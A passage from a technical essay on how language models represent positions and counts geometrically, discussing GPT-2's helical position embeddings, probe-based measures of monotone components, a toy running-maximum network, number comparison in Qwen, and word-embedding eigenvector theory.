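Shape mattered more in the team's other task, which asked questions such as which month comes four months after June. Training toward ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, while training toward evenly spaced lines raised it to 60.5%. Earlier work had found that Llama adds numbers using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so circles suit the calculation. The linear-readout account predicts this result, because under that account the best shape depends on what later layers compute.

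Ordinary fine-tuning produced the best line breaks while hardly changing the curve. An ideal helix captured 69% of the variance before ordinary fine-tuning and 73% after it, compared with 93% after helix training. Llama's original curve was evidently good enough to support much better predictions. This could be because the curve was nearly optimal, or because many shapes work about equally well for the task.

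Helix training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and on grade-school math problems from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning left both almost unchanged. If a sharper count weakens the model's other abilities, some loss is expected, but these losses could also come from training the early layers without any check on the model's predictions. Either way, the cleaner helix was a worse compromise than the slightly irregular curve that ordinary fine-tuning kept.

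## Do learned position embeddings match the predictions?

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, contains a curve similar to the one for character counts. The model has a table with one vector for each of the 1,024 positions a token can have in its input. Before the first layer, it adds the vector for a token's position to the vector for the token itself. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version, each vector has 768 entries. GPT-2 learned these entries in training, so anyone can read the curve from the model file without averaging over text. Measurements of a character count, by contrast, depend on which texts, line widths and layers researchers choose.

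Most other transformers can't be tested this way. The original transformer of 2017 used fixed sines and cosines instead of a learned table, with periods from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens (Lu and Guo, 2023, *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*). The designers put those ripples there, so they aren't evidence of what training tends to produce. Llama and most other current models use rotary encodings, which have no position vectors. Each attention head rotates the vectors it compares by an angle that grows with position, so the result depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

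### A helix in most GPT-2 models

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on the positional embeddings of GPT-2 small. Three components account for about 90% of the variance, and the positions trace a helix along them. The helix explains two patterns that others had already noticed: individual entries of the embeddings look like sine waves when plotted against position, and the similarity between positions rises and falls periodically.

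Yedidia compared nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford trained on other data. All except OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL, have a clear helix. The Stanford helices have more loops, look shakier and have less of their variance in the first three components. Stanford copied OpenAI's model sizes, so the number of available dimensions can't explain these differences. Something about the training must also affect the curve.

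Position 0 lies far from the helix, and Yedidia leaves it out of the plots. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) helps explain why it lies so far away. In layers 4 to 11, the heads' queries contain a constant part that matches the first position and points away from all the others. The vector for position 0 therefore marks the position and also draws attention to the first token, whatever the text contains.

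In OpenAI's models, the embeddings of the first 100 or so positions are further apart than the rest and lie partly outside the three main directions. For character counts, spacing could be wider near the start because low counts are more common. But if OpenAI trained GPT-2 on full windows of 1,024 tokens, as is usual, every position occurs equally often, so frequency can't explain the wider spacing here. Another possible explanation is that errors matter more near the start, where an error of five tokens is large relative to the text so far.

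After the first 100 positions, the vectors have fairly similar lengths, as Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, shows for three GPT-2 models. Gibson suggests that this keeps position from interfering with the token's meaning. If E is the token's vector and p the position's, and the two are at right angles, normalization divides their sum by

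√(‖E‖² + ‖p‖²).

If position embeddings lay on a straight line from the origin, their length ‖p‖ would grow with position, so the same word would have a weaker signal late in the text than early on. Vectors of constant length avoid this. That is a reason for the line to bend, but it doesn't explain the ripples, because a plain circular arc around the origin would also keep the length constant.

### More oscillation than three dimensions predict

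With 1,024 positions and three equally strong components, the open-line version of the theory predicts waves that complete 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cycles. The fastest has a period of 683 tokens. The calculated inner product of two position vectors, averaged over all pairs at the same distance, first reaches zero at a distance of about 220 tokens and is lowest at about 410. It then rises somewhat but stays negative. Adding an equally strong constant to all the vectors moves the first zero to about 280 tokens and allows one small second peak.

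Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, averaged the cosine similarities in GPT-2's tables by distance in the same way. They found smooth, periodic oscillations in every size of the model, whereas the prediction allows at most one rebound. They don't give the distance between the peaks, and Yedidia doesn't count the loops, so the frequency remains unpublished. But the repeated peaks suggest that the curve contains faster waves than the three slowest.

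A helix can have faster waves without extra dimensions because its two circular coordinates can oscillate at any frequency. A matrix can move every point on a helix the same distance along the curve, which an attention head could use to look back a fixed number of tokens from any position. Commenters on Yedidia's post proposed this explanation, and one also gave an early version of the capacity-resolution account, in which a long line has to curl up to stay close to the origin.

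Luo and Love also examined versions of GPT-2 small trained only on neuroscience articles. The similarity between position embeddings in these models falls weakly until positions are about 450 tokens apart, dips below zero and returns to zero. This pattern is closer to the prediction for three slow waves. It appeared whether the models read the articles forward, backward or in permuted order, so ordinary word order can't be the cause.

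### How precisely could a head read the position?

The values below are the resolutions that different codes would allow, calculated with the length formula from the theory section. The calculations use 1,024 positions, vectors with an average squared length of 1, and noise of 0.1 in each direction. Each value is an average over the whole curve, although codes made of half-waves change more slowly near the ends.

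| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbors | Typical small error (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal half-waves | 3 | 0.007 | 15 |
| 6 equal half-waves | 6 | 0.012 | 8 |
| 30 equal half-waves | 30 | 0.054 | 1.8 |
| 56 equal half-waves | 56 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Fixed sines and cosines | 768 | 0.23 | 0.4 |

GPT-2's small components could improve its resolution a lot. If the roughly 9% of the variance outside the three main directions formed one wave with a period of 19 tokens, the typical small error would fall from 15 tokens to about one. However, the slow waves would only be accurate to 15 tokens, which often isn't enough to identify which 19-token cycle a token is in, so the table would also need waves with periods in between.

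In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) fitted a linear regression to recover the position from GPT-2's vectors for 512 positions. The average error on held-out positions was only 1.03 tokens, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 has fast waves. They added no noise, so the only source of error was irregularity in the table itself. If the 9% were pure noise, spread evenly over all 768 directions, each direction would have noise of only 0.011, and three slow waves would already allow errors as small as about 1.6 tokens. The regression also doesn't show how well a head can read the position once the model has added the token's vector.

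Wang and Chen's comparison with two other models is more of a problem for the capacity-resolution account. BERT and RoBERTa also have position vectors with 768 entries, and both spread their variance over more components than GPT-2 does. According to the account, they should therefore have finer resolution than GPT-2, yet the average errors were 6.06 tokens for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT.

Wang and Chen attribute this to the training task. BERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so rough information about which words are nearby may be enough. GPT-2 predicts the next token using only the text before it. Their explanation implies that the code depends more on how useful position is than on how much space is available.

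The training procedure also affects BERT's table. Its similarity matrix has a break at position 128, because BERT trained first on sequences of 128 tokens and later on sequences of 512. RoBERTa's table doesn't have this break. But when Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with smaller batches, its table looked much like BERT's apart from the break. Extra components in such tables may be poorly learned noise rather than additional waves.

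### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

Some attention heads, called previous-token heads, attend mostly to the token just before the current one. The model needs them to copy text. Its induction heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. To find that token, they rely on a record of what came before each token, which the previous-token heads provide. A position error of 15 tokens would seem to make it impossible to pick out the previous token.

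The most obvious way for a head to attend to the previous token is to shift the current position back one place and give the highest score to the position that matches. This would be nearly impossible on a curve made of three slow half-waves, because moving one place away from the match lowers the score by only about 0.002% of its maximum. For a softmax to give the matching token ten times as much attention as its neighbor, their scores must differ by 2.3. The maximum score would therefore have to be about 100,000, which is not realistic.

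A head can produce the same difference of 2.3 with a much smaller scale if it scores tokens by how far they lie in the direction of travel along the curve. The score then rises steadily with position, by about 0.7% of the overall scale per token, so a scale of about 350 is enough. Later tokens would score higher, but GPT-2 blocks attention to them, so the head only has to avoid attending to the current token.

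The early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small work this way. In head 2 of layer 2, for example, scores rise toward later positions, but the head lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, so the previous token usually has the highest score. If the same word appears twice in a row, the head lowers both scores and the method fails.

GPT-2 small doesn't need fine detail in its position embedding table, since replacing each group of ten neighboring position vectors with their average hardly changes the model's output. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. The model must therefore have another source of precise position information.

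Causal masking, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, gives the model positional detail that doesn't have to come from the embedding table. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens, and their output changes as the number of earlier tokens grows. The residual stream contains this detail by layer 2, and averaging its positional part in groups of ten at that point badly disrupts head 2 of layer 2.

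Head 11 of layer 4 combines the outputs of several early previous-token heads. It gives the previous token about 100 times as much attention as all other tokens together, and applying the same averaging just before layer 4 barely affects the head. Using only the model's weights, Wang (2026) found in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that, of all the heads that write to GPT-2 small's five induction heads, this one's output best matches the information they use to choose which earlier tokens to attend to.

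Previous-token attention can work even if the position table's resolution is only 15 tokens, because GPT-2 uses the curve for rough position and gets more precise position information elsewhere. This makes a low-dimensional table easier to understand, but it weakens the idea that the ripples exist to keep neighboring positions apart, since GPT-2 still works when ten neighboring positions in a row have identical vectors. A more plausible version of the account is that the curve distinguishes positions tens of tokens apart, which takes far fewer dimensions.

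Other heads may use the curve differently. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a mechanism that GPT-2 seems to use to measure the distance between two copies of the same token. This mechanism needs only a smooth curve, so it would not require evenly spaced waves or an exact sliding matrix.

### The curve in later layers

Feeding GPT-2 the same token 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector shows the positional part of later activations. In GPT-2 small, this part is still a helix at layer 2. Its three main directions are within 8 to 10 degrees of those in the position embedding table, but the helix follows a different path through them, so a head in layer 2 can't rely on the original position vectors as templates.

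The ripples persist into the middle layers on ordinary text. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran excerpts from old books through GPT-2 and averaged the activations at each position over texts and layers. They call the model GPT-2 Large but say it has 12 blocks, which fits GPT-2 small. They plotted every pair of the first six components, and all 15 plots show an orderly pattern. The smaller components therefore also contain positional structure, although three account for most of the variance in the table.

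In the same analysis of Llama-7B, which uses rotary encodings, the first positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud. Even this pattern disappears in the later components. A rippled curve in the residual stream is apparently less necessary when a model gets relative position inside its attention heads. Ning and colleagues note that the tail might not be a position code, since the outputs of attention heads may become more alike as the heads average over more tokens.

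Lu and Guo found that the positional part still follows a helix in the deeper layers of a transformer with fixed sines and cosines. The designers supplied those waves, so the finding shows only that later layers can preserve a rippled curve.

Wang tested how much copying depends on the table's two largest components. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens again, and Wang measured how much better the model predicted the second half than the first. Removing the two components from the residual stream at every layer reduced this advantage by 31% in GPT-2 small but by only about 2% in the medium and large versions.

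These prompts cover only the first quarter of GPT-2's context, so a wave that takes 1,024 tokens to complete half a cycle barely changes over them. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the largest waves help with distant positions. Still, it shows that the components with the most variance need not matter most for copying. Wang also chose two directions from those that many heads read or write, favoring those with much information about position and little about tokens. Removing these two directions eliminated 82 to 92% of the advantage in the three GPT-2 models, though it harmed prediction of ordinary text more.

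### Why does the table use so few dimensions?

The capacity-resolution account assumes that dimensions are scarce, but GPT-2's position table could have used all 768. The scarcity must come from sharing the space with other information. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token's embedding, so any direction used for position becomes harder to use for the token's meaning.

The geometry fits this idea. Gibson found that the cosine between a token vector and a position vector is at most 0.15, with the maximum coming from an unusual token, so the model keeps position and meaning mostly in separate directions. This shows that GPT-2 avoids interference, but not that a fourth or tenth large position component would have made predictions worse.

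Wider models should have more room for position. If scarcity limits the curve, they should use more waves and have a narrower peak of similarity. Luo and Love's comparison of existing models doesn't show a consistent trend:

| Model family | Training text | Models with clear periodic similarity | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | web pages | all sizes | – |
| Galactica | academic papers | 125M and 1.3B parameters | 6.7B is close to a steady decline |
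| OPT | general text | 350M | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B lose the pattern |
| CodeParrot | Python code | 110M | 1.5B has a different pattern |

The account could explain why some larger models lose their oscillations, because spare dimensions allow a narrow peak without ringing. But OPT's smallest model has no oscillations either, and GPT-2 has them at every size. The largest CodeParrot model also differs from the GPT-2 model of the same size, so the training text or procedure must matter too.

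GPT-2 XL is the least helical of the nine models in Yedidia's three-component plots, yet Luo and Love see oscillations in its similarity matrix. Its position embeddings may contain more waves than three components can display, which would explain both observations. The variance of each component would show whether they do.

One controlled experiment would vary the models' width and keep the number of layers, the training text and the context length fixed. Another would keep the width fixed and double the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. If the network can use only a fixed number of dimensions for position, the period of every wave should double and the central band should become twice as wide. If it needs a fixed resolution in tokens, the periods should stay the same and the number of dimensions should roughly double.

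One reader of Yedidia's post asked whether GPT-2 could learn just three numbers per position and use a fixed map to turn them into 768. Yedidia expected this to work, perhaps slightly worse than the full table. Researchers could measure how much each added dimension improves prediction by training the same model this way with one, two, three, six and twelve numbers per position. If the loss stopped falling after three, the model's limited need for position information would explain GPT-2's low-dimensional table without assuming a shortage of space.

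## How large should the monotone component be, and how large is it?

GPT-2's early previous-token heads score tokens by how far along the position curve they lie, so they need a direction that rises with position more than they need ripples. More generally, the linear-readout account holds that the monotone component should be large where later layers use the order of the values and can be small elsewhere. This is hard to test with a linear probe, because a probe can recover the value from almost any smooth curve.

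### Four ways to read a value

Later layers can do at least four things with a count, and each favors a different curve.

The first is regression, which computes a number close to 42 from the vector for 42, as a linear probe does. It only requires that some weighted sum of the coordinates approximate the value. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) derives how many dimensions regression needs when each value has a cloud of noisy vectors. It needs more when the clouds are wider or have more dimensions, and fewer when larger errors are acceptable. If there is no noise and the points are linearly independent, a linear map can give them any labels. A probe could therefore perfectly fit 150 value means in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, even if the counts were shuffled, so its score is informative only on data it wasn't fitted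 to.

Naming the exact value means scoring all 150 candidates and picking the one with the highest score. If each candidate can have its own constant, one scheme that always works gives candidate j the score 2x·μⱼ − ‖μⱼ‖², where x is the vector to be read and μⱼ is the mean vector for value j. This equals ‖x‖² − ‖x − μⱼ‖², so the candidate whose mean is nearest to x scores highest. If x is the mean for count 42, then 42 outscores 43 by the squared distance between their means. Greater distance between neighboring means therefore makes naming easier, whatever order the values come in.

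To compare two values, a network can subtract their positions along one direction. The direction has to put the values in the right order, but their spacing doesn't matter much, so a logarithmic scale works too. A half-wave cosine also puts all 150 counts in order, but it is nearly flat at the ends. The step from 1 to 2 is about a thirtieth the size of a step in the middle, so noise would often reverse the order of counts near the ends.

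Shifting by an offset requires a matrix that moves every point along the curve by that offset. Dorrell and colleagues showed that sine-cosine pairs allow this. But matching by inner product also requires vectors of about equal length, which rules out a long straight ramp. So matching at an offset favors a small monotone component, while comparison favors a large one.

### What a linear probe's score is worth

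Suppose a count's vector has only one coordinate that varies, a cosine that completes half a wave over the line. Let x run from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end, with all positions equally common. The covariance of x and cos πx is −2/π², and their variances are 1/12 and ½. A linear probe that predicts x from the cosine therefore has

R² = (2/π²)² / (½ · 1/12) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

For a line of 150 characters, this means a typical error of 5.2 characters, even without noise. Adding the cosine with 1.5 cycles raises R² to 0.998, and then adding the one with 2.5 cycles raises it to 0.999. Cosines with a whole number of cycles add nothing, because they are symmetric around the middle of the line.

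Probes do worse on a closed circle. One sine-cosine pair gives an R² of 0.61, two give 0.76 and three give the 0.83 mentioned earlier. The fit is worse because the count has to jump from 150 back to 1 where the circle closes, and slow waves reproduce jumps badly.

Karkada and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Take L values on a circle, and assume that slower waves have at least as much variance as faster ones. If the probe uses the first r principal components, the share of the variation it misses is at most

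(12/π²) · L²/(L² − 1) · 1/(r − 1).

With six components this is about 0.24, so R² is at least 0.76. The exact R² for three pairs of waves is the 0.83 given above. The error falls as 1/r on a circle, but only as 1/√r for positions on a two-dimensional map. For half-waves on a line it falls much faster, roughly as the inverse cube of the number of waves.

The team tested the predicted scaling by decoding historical years from word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The scaling held as they added components. But when the number of components reached the number of training examples, the probe fitted its training data almost perfectly and its error on years it hadn't seen rose sharply. This is the same labeling problem that appears in Slatton and colleagues' theory.

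Curves on a line don't always consist of exact half-waves. If similarity decays exponentially, by a factor of e over 75 characters on a line of 150, Karkada and colleagues' equations give a slowest wave of about 0.65 cycles. That wave alone has an R² of 0.95, even though it falls rather than rises over the first and last 17 characters. If similarity decays much faster, the slowest wave approaches a full cycle and its R² approaches 0.61.

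For Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count, Gurnee and colleagues report a linear probe with an R² of 0.985. This almost exactly matches the half-wave's 0.986, but it isn't evidence for a half-wave, because a perfectly straight code would score 0.987 if the model's own count were typically off by 5 characters. Six half-waves would allow 0.999, so if Haiku's six-dimensional curve resembles this code, its score reflects counting errors more than the shape of the curve.

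The half-wave figure also assumes that all counts are equally common. Gurnee and colleagues used line widths from 15 to 150, so low counts were more common than high ones. With equal amounts of text at each width, the half-wave's R² drops to about 0.97, and the match disappears.

### Measuring the excess

It is more useful to run the regression in the other direction and predict the vectors from the value. Fit the value means with a straight line,

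μᵥ ≈ μ̄ + b(v − v̄),

where v̄ is the average value, μ̄ is the average of the value means and b is a vector. The share of the value means' total variance that this line explains can be called the ramp share:

ramp share = Var(v) · ‖b‖² / total variance.

The ramp share weights each direction by the curve's variance along it, so directions in which the curve barely moves contribute little, even though a probe can give them large weights. The values below follow from the formulas for each curve.

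| Curve | Probe R² without noise | Ramp share |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One half-wave | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Random walk in many dimensions | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Ideal helix with three turns | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Six half-waves of equal strength | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Circle with equal waves of 1, 2 and 3 cycles | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The probe gives nearly the same result for the first five curves, although their ramp shares range from 0.17 to 1. The ramp share can also mislead. No direction rises all the way around the circle in the last row, but its ramp share is still 0.14 because part of a slow sine wave resembles a ramp.

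A random walk, in which each vector is the previous one plus a random step, is a useful baseline because nobody designed it to represent order. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that the first principal component of a long walk in many dimensions is a half-wave cosine that accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance. So a first component can rise steadily with the value and account for most of the variance just because neighboring values have similar vectors.

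To support the linear-readout account, the ramp share has to be larger than a code made only of waves would produce. A reasonable measure of the excess is

excess = measured ramp share − ramp share predicted by the faster waves.

To calculate how large the monotone component should be, one would measure the variance of each half-wave in the value means and fit a rule to all but the slowest. The rule might be that all half-waves have equal strength, or that their strength declines as exponential similarity implies. The fitted rule then predicts the strength of the slowest half-wave and the ramp's share of the whole code. A real ramp would barely affect the fit, because 98.6% of its variance lies in the slowest half-wave, which the fit excludes. For a logarithmic code, the ramp should be a straight line in log v instead of v.

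The rule used to set the baseline determines whether a measured ramp share of 0.5 would be an excess. With six equally strong waves, the baseline is 0.17, so 0.5 would be a large excess. If the variances fall as they do in a random walk, the baseline is 0.60, so there would be no excess.

Nobody has published a ramp share for Haiku's count or GPT-2's positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues found the steadily rising part of the character-count curve on the third principal component. A third component can explain at most a third of the variance, so that part is not dominant. However, slow waves on the first two components would also contribute to the ramp share.

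Selecting neurons by linear correlation can make a code look more monotone than it is. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to numbers in 17 language models. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number returned only those whose activity steadily rises or falls, because a neuron whose activity peaks in the middle of the range has a low linear correlation. Yet every model had hundreds to thousands of these peaked neurons. They were common among the 30 best-tuned neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but rare or absent among those in Qwen models.

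### A network that finds the running maximum

Comparison and naming have different requirements, so a network that does both should show whether each shapes its own part of the curve. Hindupur and colleagues trained such a network to read 100 random numbers between 1 and 1,000 and, after each one, output the largest so far. Every number has a trained vector with 128 entries. The single attention layer has no trained matrices. It scores each number so far by the inner product of its vector with the current number's vector, then averages the vectors, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A second trained table turns the average into a score for each possible answer, without adding constants. All four training runs exceeded 99.9% accuracy.

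The team proves three theorems, which assume that attention goes only to the highest-scoring number. The first is that larger numbers must have longer vectors. If 700 came earlier and the current number is 300, the network has to give 700 a higher score than it gives 300. This is possible only if the vector for 700 is longer and the angle between the two vectors is small enough.

The second theorem shows that, for fixed margins between successive numbers, the vectors with the smallest total squared length all lie on one ray from the origin. That would be a pure ramp, but as explained earlier, a readout without constants can't identify numbers on a ray. A straight line that misses the origin is enough to solve this, so the network doesn't need a curve. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce the ray, because the training objective didn't penalize long vectors.

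For the third theorem, the team splits each vector into an order component along one direction and a readout component perpendicular to it. The difference between two attention scores is then the sum of an order term and a readout term. If the order term always has the larger magnitude, the order component alone determines comparisons. Under a similar condition, the readout component determines naming. The theorem shows that the two components can divide the tasks this way, but not that a network will learn to do so.

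The trained networks largely learned the monotone component. The first principal component accounts for about 70% of the variance of the number vectors and rises almost steadily with the number. That share is only nine percentage points higher than in a random walk, so the size alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that this component accounts for a median of 99.8% of the variation in attention scores.

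The first component orders close neighbors less reliably. For numbers one apart, the third theorem's condition for comparison holds in only 45% of cases, and the most common reason it fails is that the first component has the two in the wrong order. A network given just two adjacent numbers was right 97% of the time if the larger came second but only 56% if it came first. Over all pairs with the larger number first, the order term was a slightly better predictor than the numerical gap of which pairs the network would get right.

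The team tested what each component does by replacing one at a time. Suppose the second number in a sequence is 300. An order patch replaces the order component of its vector with that of 700 and leaves the rest unchanged. The network should then treat the number as 700 in comparisons but still output it as 300, so it should keep outputting 300 even after a 500 appears. The patch had this effect on order at 40% of the relevant positions and changed the value output for the number at fewer than 1%. A readout patch, which replaces the readout component instead, changed that value at 92% of positions and the order at fewer than 3%.

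The 40% is low partly because the attention layer takes an average. When a later number was close to 700, the patched number usually still had the highest attention score, but not by enough to determine the output. In a second experiment, the team replaced the true maximum with a decoy smaller than the previous maximum, then gave the decoy the true maximum's order component. The network output the decoy 87% of the time.

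Patches along the second principal component or random directions had no such effects. But they also changed the vectors much less (by an average of 2.2 and 1.1, compared with 12.5 along the first component), so this control doesn't fully separate the effect of a patch's direction from the effect of its size.

The patches show that the network uses the monotone direction to compare numbers, but not that the direction formed during training because the task required comparison. Testing this requires changing the readout and retraining the network, which the team did in two ways.

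| Version | Accuracy | Variance in the first component | Shape of the number vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.96% | 70% | ordered direction plus a curve |
| Attention by distance | 96.3% | 2.7% | no ordered direction |
| Naming by distance | 99.0% | 69.3% | ordered direction plus a curve |

In the second version, the attention score is the negative squared distance between two vectors. Each number is then closest to itself, so an earlier, larger number can never score highest for a smaller current one. The monotone direction disappeared, and the vectors spread over about 60 components. This is the best evidence in the study for the linear-readout account, because the geometry changed when the readout did. But the network still solved most of the task, by a method the team didn't analyze, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout.

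The third version picks the number whose template vector is nearest to the output, which amounts to adding a constant to each candidate's score. With these constants, a ray would be enough to identify every number, but the network still learned the same curve. So the curve can't be explained entirely by the fact that a ray can't be read without constants. This version also trained on a tenth as many sequences for more passes, so it doesn't match the original exactly.

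The linear-readout account thus explains the ramp in this network better than the curve. Even with constants, a ray gives neighboring numbers small margins, and a curve could widen them, as the capacity-resolution account suggests. The team didn't vary the number of dimensions or add noise, so the experiment can't confirm this. They point instead to a regularity whose cause they don't know. For numbers below 800, a function of distance alone reproduces about 81% of the variation in the cosines between readout components, which favors wave-shaped coordinates.

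As noted earlier, an accurate probe of this network points in a very different direction from the order component. Waves alone can produce such a gap. To reproduce a ramp exactly, a probe has to compensate for weak waves with larger weights. If the amplitude of the half-waves falls with the square of their frequency, every wave that contributes gets the same weight. With 25 such waves, the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the slowest one, even though that wave alone predicts the value with an R² of 0.986.

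### Comparing numbers in Qwen

A language model has many uses for numbers, so it may not divide the work so neatly. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 28 layers. The model correctly gave the maximum of two numbers for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

After layer 13, the vectors for the first number lie on a curve. The team used 128 examples to train a single direction, u, so that changing a vector's position along it would change which number the model picked, and then tested it on 400 others. For example, given 12 and 61, the model answers 61. When the team gave the vector for 12 the position along u that 99 would have, the model answered 12 rather than 99, because it works out which of the two numbers is larger and then copies that number from the prompt.

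An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's magnitude to the position of the second. The vector at that position then holds both numbers, each along its own direction, and these directions, v₁ and v₂, are nearly perpendicular. In the plane they span, a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.

The table shows how often different replacements made the model pick the changed number, scored by the first digit of its answer.

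| Part of the vector replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94% | – |
| Whole vector after layer 13, at the first number | 7% | – |
| v₂, at the second number | 0% | 79% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, at the second number | 81% | 95% |
| Whole vector after layer 14, at the second number | 82.5% | 98.5% |

Replacing the plane works nearly as well as replacing the whole vector, with a difference of less than four percentage points. The model seems to have a curved structure but makes little use of it for this task.

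The result for u is harder to interpret. Replacing this one direction succeeded 94% of the time, while replacing the whole vector succeeded only 7%. The whole vector contains other information about the number, which may conflict with the prompt. But a trained direction can also push the model into states it doesn't normally reach, and the team acknowledges that this kind of search can find shortcuts. The result for v₂ is more convincing, because v₂ is the first principal component of the vectors at the second number, and the team didn't use the model's answers to choose it.

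The patching experiments also leave out the comparisons for which ripples should matter most. The two numbers always had different first digits and were more than 10 apart, and a coarse direction is enough to order pairs such as 12 and 61. On the capacity-resolution account, faster waves help with neighbors such as 42 and 43, for which the running-maximum network's order direction was least reliable. Qwen gets these pairs right too, but the patches don't show which part of its vectors it uses for them. The patches show that the plane is sufficient to change the answer, but the model might have another way to compare numbers if the plane were removed.

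The neurons that read the plane show why local detectors aren't enough evidence of a curve. Twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 do much of the comparison. Those in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and those in layer 15 combine their outputs into a comparison that works over the whole range. An ordinary neuron with a single threshold can't single out the middle of a straight line, but Qwen's neurons multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate, so they can respond to a middle range even when their input isn't curved.

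Positions along u are roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number, which suits a direction used for comparison. Logarithmic spacing also appears in other models and tasks. Cacioli found that differences in log magnitude account for 55–63% of the variation in dissimilarity between number vectors in the models tested, while the number of digits accounts for 8–15%. Qwen may also be an unusually favorable case for a monotone direction, since *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls dominate in that family.

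When comparing three numbers, the model again uses one direction per number and adds them together. It then records at each number whether it is the largest so far. The linear readout therefore isn't limited to pairs, but this doesn't explain the shape of the curve. Nobody has trained a version of Qwen that never needs to compare numbers, and the slowest wave of an ordinary rippled curve might have given the model a usable direction anyway.

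### Does the need to compare shape the character count?

Haiku uses its counts in both ways. Its boundary heads match counts at an offset, and its late layers compare the characters remaining with the length of the next word. The curves in those layers are straighter, which could be because of the comparison or because they cover only 15 values.

The short range alone can produce a high ramp share. The circle with equal waves of one, two and three cycles has a ramp share of 0.14 over all 150 counts, but about 0.95 over any 15 neighboring ones. In the later layers, the ramp share could therefore exceed the circle's by at most about five percentage points, so even a perfectly straight curve there would barely distinguish the two accounts.

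A patch like the one in the running-maximum study could show whether Haiku uses a ramp. It would replace only the part of a count's vector that lies along b, the direction of the fitted straight line, and leave the ripples unchanged. If the boundary heads rely on rotating the whole curve, the patch should weaken their match, because the new vector would no longer lie on the curve. If some later step only compares magnitudes, that step should respond as though the count had changed.

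One could test whether comparison creates the ramp by training two sets of small networks on counts from 1 to 150, with the same number of dimensions and the same noise. One set would report whether the count exceeds a limit, and the other would detect when it is exactly eight below the limit. Both would also have to name the count, so that neither could discard the fine detail. Under the linear-readout account, the ramp share should be clearly larger in the first set. If the two shares were equal, the need to compare values would not explain the size of the monotone component.

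## Could text statistics or PCA produce the same ripples?

Word embedding models such as word2vec give each word one vector, learned only from which words appear near each other. They have no later layers that could compare the vectors or move them along a curve. Yet their vectors for the months form a circle, and their vectors for the years form a rippled curve. If text statistics alone can produce these shapes, a rippled curve in a transformer is not much evidence that the network needed one. The ripples could also come from the analysis, because PCA turns almost any smooth sequence of vectors into waves.

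### From word counts to waves

The theory of Karkada and colleagues starts from a table of how often words appear together. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them in the same stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The table's entry is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The table's entry for two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts. If they occur together twice as often, the entry is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, close to the natural logarithm of 2. Earlier work showed that word2vec learns vectors whose inner products approximately match this table. The vectors' principal components are then the table's eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

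We now consider only the words for years, and suppose that how often two years appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. If the last year were followed by the first, forming a circle, the table would be circulant and its eigenvectors would be sines and cosines, as in the theory section. Years have a first and a last value, which makes the problem harder, but it can be solved exactly if the entries decay exponentially with the time between years.

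Let x run from −1 to 1 over the range, and let the entry for two values be exp(−|x − y|/σ), where σ is the kernel length. On a line of 150 characters, σ = 1 means that similarity falls by a factor of e every 75 characters. This function has a convenient property. If we subtract σ² times its second derivative from it, everything cancels except a spike at x = y. Applying the same operation to both sides of the eigenvector equation turns it into

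2σφ = λ(φ − σ²φ″),

where φ is the eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue. The solutions are waves with φ″ = −k²φ (plus a constant for some of them, to keep their average at zero), and rearranging gives the variance of wave n:

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²).

The ends of the range determine which kₙ are possible. With the average vector subtracted, k must satisfy tan k = −σk for the sines and tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines.

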